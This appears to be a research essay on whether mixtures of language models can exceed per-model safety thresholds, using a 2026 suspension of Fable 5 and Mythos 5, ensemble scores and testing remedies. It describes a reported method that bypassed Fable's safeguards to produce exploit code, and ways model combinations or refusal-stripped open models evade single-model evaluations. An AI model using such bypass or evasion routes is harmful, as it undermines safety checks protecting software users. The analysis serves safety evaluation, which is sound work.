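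Once someone has listed all the capabilities and rules, a computer can quickly check whether a given group of agents can reach a forbidden goal. Making the list is difficult because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. In Spera's basic model, a capability is either present or absent, but a language model being tested usually succeeds only some of the time.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that send each other messages. It treats the system as one bigger agent, so the results for single agents apply to the system but not to its parts. For one class of systems, watching a fixed number of steps, of the form Nⁿ for n agents, is enough to decide whether the system is safe. If N is 1,000, checking one agent takes 1,000 steps and checking a system of three takes a billion.

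### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, customers suddenly lost access to two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and some people claimed that mixtures of other models could replace them. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off all its customers.

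According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. CNN also reported the suspension and its end, so Anthropic is not the only source for the main events. The CNN report, Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), quoted a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about approving Fable 5.

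The reason for the order is less certain. Gold reports that the government acted after Amazon found a method that, according to the government, bypassed Fable's safeguards and gave users Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic disputes this and says the method led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration.

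Anthropic tested these models one at a time. That was enough for its point, because a single weaker model that can do the same thing shows that the capability was already available. But the tests can't show that the other models, working together, fall short of what Mythos can do.

### Fusion and Fugu as substitutes

Thomas introduced Fusion on 29 May, eleven days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so OpenRouter had not built it in response to the suspension. Newer scores in June made it look like a possible substitute for Fable, because some panels without Fable scored higher on the DRACO research tasks than Fable did alone.

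Suppose Fable's score of 65.3 had been a danger threshold. In OpenRouter's own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 60.0 or less alone but 68.3 together, so three models below the threshold would have formed a system above it. That system would still have outscored Fable if Fable had received full marks on the seven tasks its filters blocked. Opus 4.8 fused with itself scored 65.5, about the same as Fable, so a developer who tested Opus only on its own could have misjudged where it stood, even without considering other companies' models.

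None of this shows that Fusion is equivalent to Fable in general, because DRACO leaves out long tasks. For programming, Thomas recommends that an ordinary coding model do the routine work and call Fusion only for questions that justify the extra time and money, such as how to structure a program.

Sakana AI made a broader claim when it launched Fugu Ultra ten days after the suspension, saying that the system stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview and offered frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Mythos Preview was an earlier model than the suspended Mythos 5. Neither Fable nor Mythos Preview was in Fugu's pool, so any match in performance would have come from other models.

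For the comparison, Sakana AI used scores reported by the models' developers. When Fable 5 and Mythos Preview both had scores on a benchmark, it used the higher one, which made the comparison harder for Fugu Ultra. But the developers may have used different harnesses, a problem that also affects Fugu Ultra's reported leads over its own members.

Early users were less impressed. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ethan Mollick, who found Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow". His usual programming tests took 30 minutes, and the results fell short of Fable's. Other users had similar complaints, though several liked its code reviews. One user had Fugu Ultra and Opus 4.8 each build a copy of Crossy Road. Fugu Ultra finished in 22 minutes for $7.32 and Opus in 79 minutes for $37.85, but the user preferred Opus's game.

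These were individual trials without a common set of tasks or blind grading. Fable was also unavailable that week, so Mollick must have compared Fugu Ultra with Fable's results from before the suspension. The trials still matter because a mixture would have to perform well on long programming tasks to substitute for Fable, and Sakana AI published no direct test against Fable on them.

Fugu's protection against export controls is also limited. If one company withdraws its models, Fugu can use another's, but The Decoder points out that it has fewer options if several companies restrict access together. At launch, its strongest members came from three American companies, all subject to the same government.

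OpenRouter's scores support equivalence on research reports, and Sakana AI's scores make it plausible on some standard benchmarks. Neither company published a test that compared its mixture with Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the capability that led to the suspension. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model, and that Fable's safeguards prevent its users from getting the same help. Matching Fable on DRACO would therefore be weak evidence that a mixture could match Mythos at cyberattacks.

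If a mixture of available models could match Mythos, it would be harder to argue that each of those models is safe because it can't do such work alone. It would also be harder to justify restricting Mythos, since attackers could get the same result elsewhere. Anthropic's proposed scale for judging ways around safeguards already considers what people can do with widely available tools, including weaker models. To apply the scale fully, an assessor would also have to consider combinations of those tools.

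### Trask's case for combinations

On 14 June, while Fable was still suspended, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask argued in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* that no single company's model would ever lead again. He says that different models make different mistakes, so a weighted combination cancels some of them out, and that if a company releases a stronger model, the network of models incorporates it and becomes stronger still. He compares this with the internet, which linked mainframe computers into something more powerful than any one of them.

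Trask also argues that a combination draws on the data, computing power and talent behind all its members, which no single company can match. He cites OpenRouter's scores and his own experiment from six months earlier. He says he combined several frontier models and scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, higher than any of the models scored alone.

Part of this argument is true almost by definition. A network that can call every model can pass the whole task to the best one and return its answer, so with perfect choices it can't do worse than that model. But this guarantees only a tie, and only if the network has access to the best model. It had no access to Fable during the suspension. One reader asked Trask what would happen if companies banned customers from blending their models with others, and the essay contains no answer.

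A real network also has to choose well among its members' answers. The trios Chen tested scored well below their best member on average. Chen's votes were unweighted, however, so they don't refute Trask's claim about weighted combinations. Good weights would at least let the strongest model overrule the others, but they would not add much if the models mostly fail on the same questions. Trask's experiment also used multiple-choice questions, on which Chen found fewer joint failures.

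Trask predicts that adding more models would keep raising the scores, but in OpenRouter's May tests, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of two stronger models made no difference. He also predicts that combinations will always lead. On ARC-AGI-2, however, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think soon overtook Land's mixed system. A newer mixture might have retaken the lead, but someone would have had to build it and pay for it.

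The most important reply to Trask is that much of the gain comes from extra computation. Fusing Opus 4.8 with itself produced about 70% of the improvement that OpenRouter's three-model panel showed over Opus alone. Trask mentions this result as a cheap way to reach Fable's level, and he notes that several trained versions of one model can form a useful ensemble. Both points weaken his conclusion about companies, because Anthropic can run its best model many times and combine it with its own older models, including models that outsiders can't use.

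The reply doesn't cover every case. TRINITY scored 4.5 points higher with its full pool than when it used its best single model for every turn. In the ten-step example, extra computation helps A only if A can recognise a successful step and has a reasonable chance of producing one. A model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail on every attempt, and a second model may supply that knowledge in one call.

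The dispute over the source of the gain matters little for safety testing. If the gain comes from mixing models, a test of A alone misses what the other models add. If it comes from extra computation, a test that allows one short attempt underestimates A itself. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy, since a developer can give its own model more attempts without its competitors' help.

### Margins, mixed tests and published results

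The simplest remedy is to require a larger safety margin, as Clymer and colleagues suggest for unknown scaffolding. A developer could base the margin on how much combined systems have outscored their best members. Land's system gained 20 points on ARC-AGI-2. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 20 points, the developer would clear only models that score below 30%.

Adding a margin to one model's score is inexpensive and needs no access to other companies' models. But in the ten-step example, A scores 0.2% and would pass with any such margin, while the pair scores 60%. Small improvements on single steps compound over a long task. Raising the chance of success on every step from 80% to 85% raises the chance of finishing ten steps from 11% to 20%. A margin applied to each step would account for this better than one applied to the final score, if testers can identify the steps.

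The observed gains are also a poor guide to how large the margin should be. OpenRouter's cheap panel led its best member by 21.8 points in May and 4.4 in June. Vendors have reasons to publish their largest gains, and a skilled attacker wouldn't publish any. A margin large enough to cover every possible gain would block many harmless models.

Developers can test the strongest available mixture of models instead of guessing how much it gains over its best member. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as users will deploy them and letting them interact over many rounds in a closed environment. Some failures take time to spread between agents, so a test of separate questions and answers may not reveal them. A developer could run this kind of test before release by combining its new model with an orchestrator and a few leading models from other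 companies.

Such a test would detect the ten-step pair's ability if it included the right partner. The model that adds most to A is one that succeeds where A fails, as C did in the ten-question example, and it may not be the model that scores highest on public benchmarks. Testers could use earlier results to find such partners, then spend most of their budget on a few promising combinations.

When testers combine a new model with other companies' closed models, those companies' safeguards would still be on. Testers can retrain open models to refuse less, as an attacker could. A practical minimum would therefore be to test an unrestricted version of the new model together with unrestricted open models. If that system failed at a task, the test would show only that this mixture of models couldn't do it with this orchestrator and budget.

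Publishing results for every question would let people assess combinations that no developer has tested. If two companies use the same tasks and graders, anyone could then count the tasks that at least one of their models solved. Running the tests need not be expensive for short questions. Chen spent about $111 on the large set of mathematics and science runs, which covered up to 67 models, though long tasks with tools cost far more.

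Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Detailed tasks about weapons could help an attacker, and a public test can end up in the next model's training data. Developers could instead publish a code number for each task and whether the model succeeded on it, or give the full results to a regulator.

Free-text tasks are more useful than multiple-choice questions for this purpose because they give a tighter limit and are closer to what an attacker would need to do. Chen found a ceiling of 100% on GPQA-Diamond with answer options, which could not show that a system scores below any threshold.

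Even complete results for whole tasks would not cover systems that alternate between models, as the 0.4% ceiling in the ten-step example shows. Results for single steps would help if different developers divided the tasks into the same steps. For synthesis, outsiders would also need the members' full answers to run an aggregator on, but answers to dangerous tasks may be too harmful to publish.

Developers would also have to repeat all these tests when a new model appears, because it could supply an ability that an older model lacks, even if the older model hasn't changed. A developer could limit the work by re-testing only when a new model succeeds on tasks that its own models failed. Published results would help it notice when this happens.

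Repeating the tests only when a new model is released would miss other changes. Poetiq's work on ARC-AGI-2 shows how much a better harness can get from a model already on sale. Prices are also falling. Chen estimates that the cost of a given level of capability fell about 14-fold between 2024 and 2026, so an attacker with a fixed budget can afford many more attempts than the original testers assumed. Developers would therefore have to repeat the tests from time to time even if nobody released a new model.

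Re-testing also can't prevent harm that occurs between the new release and the new result. If the result is bad, a company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs as an online service, as Anthropic did on 12 June. It can't withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, so the tests before an open release need to allow for stronger partners that don't exist yet.
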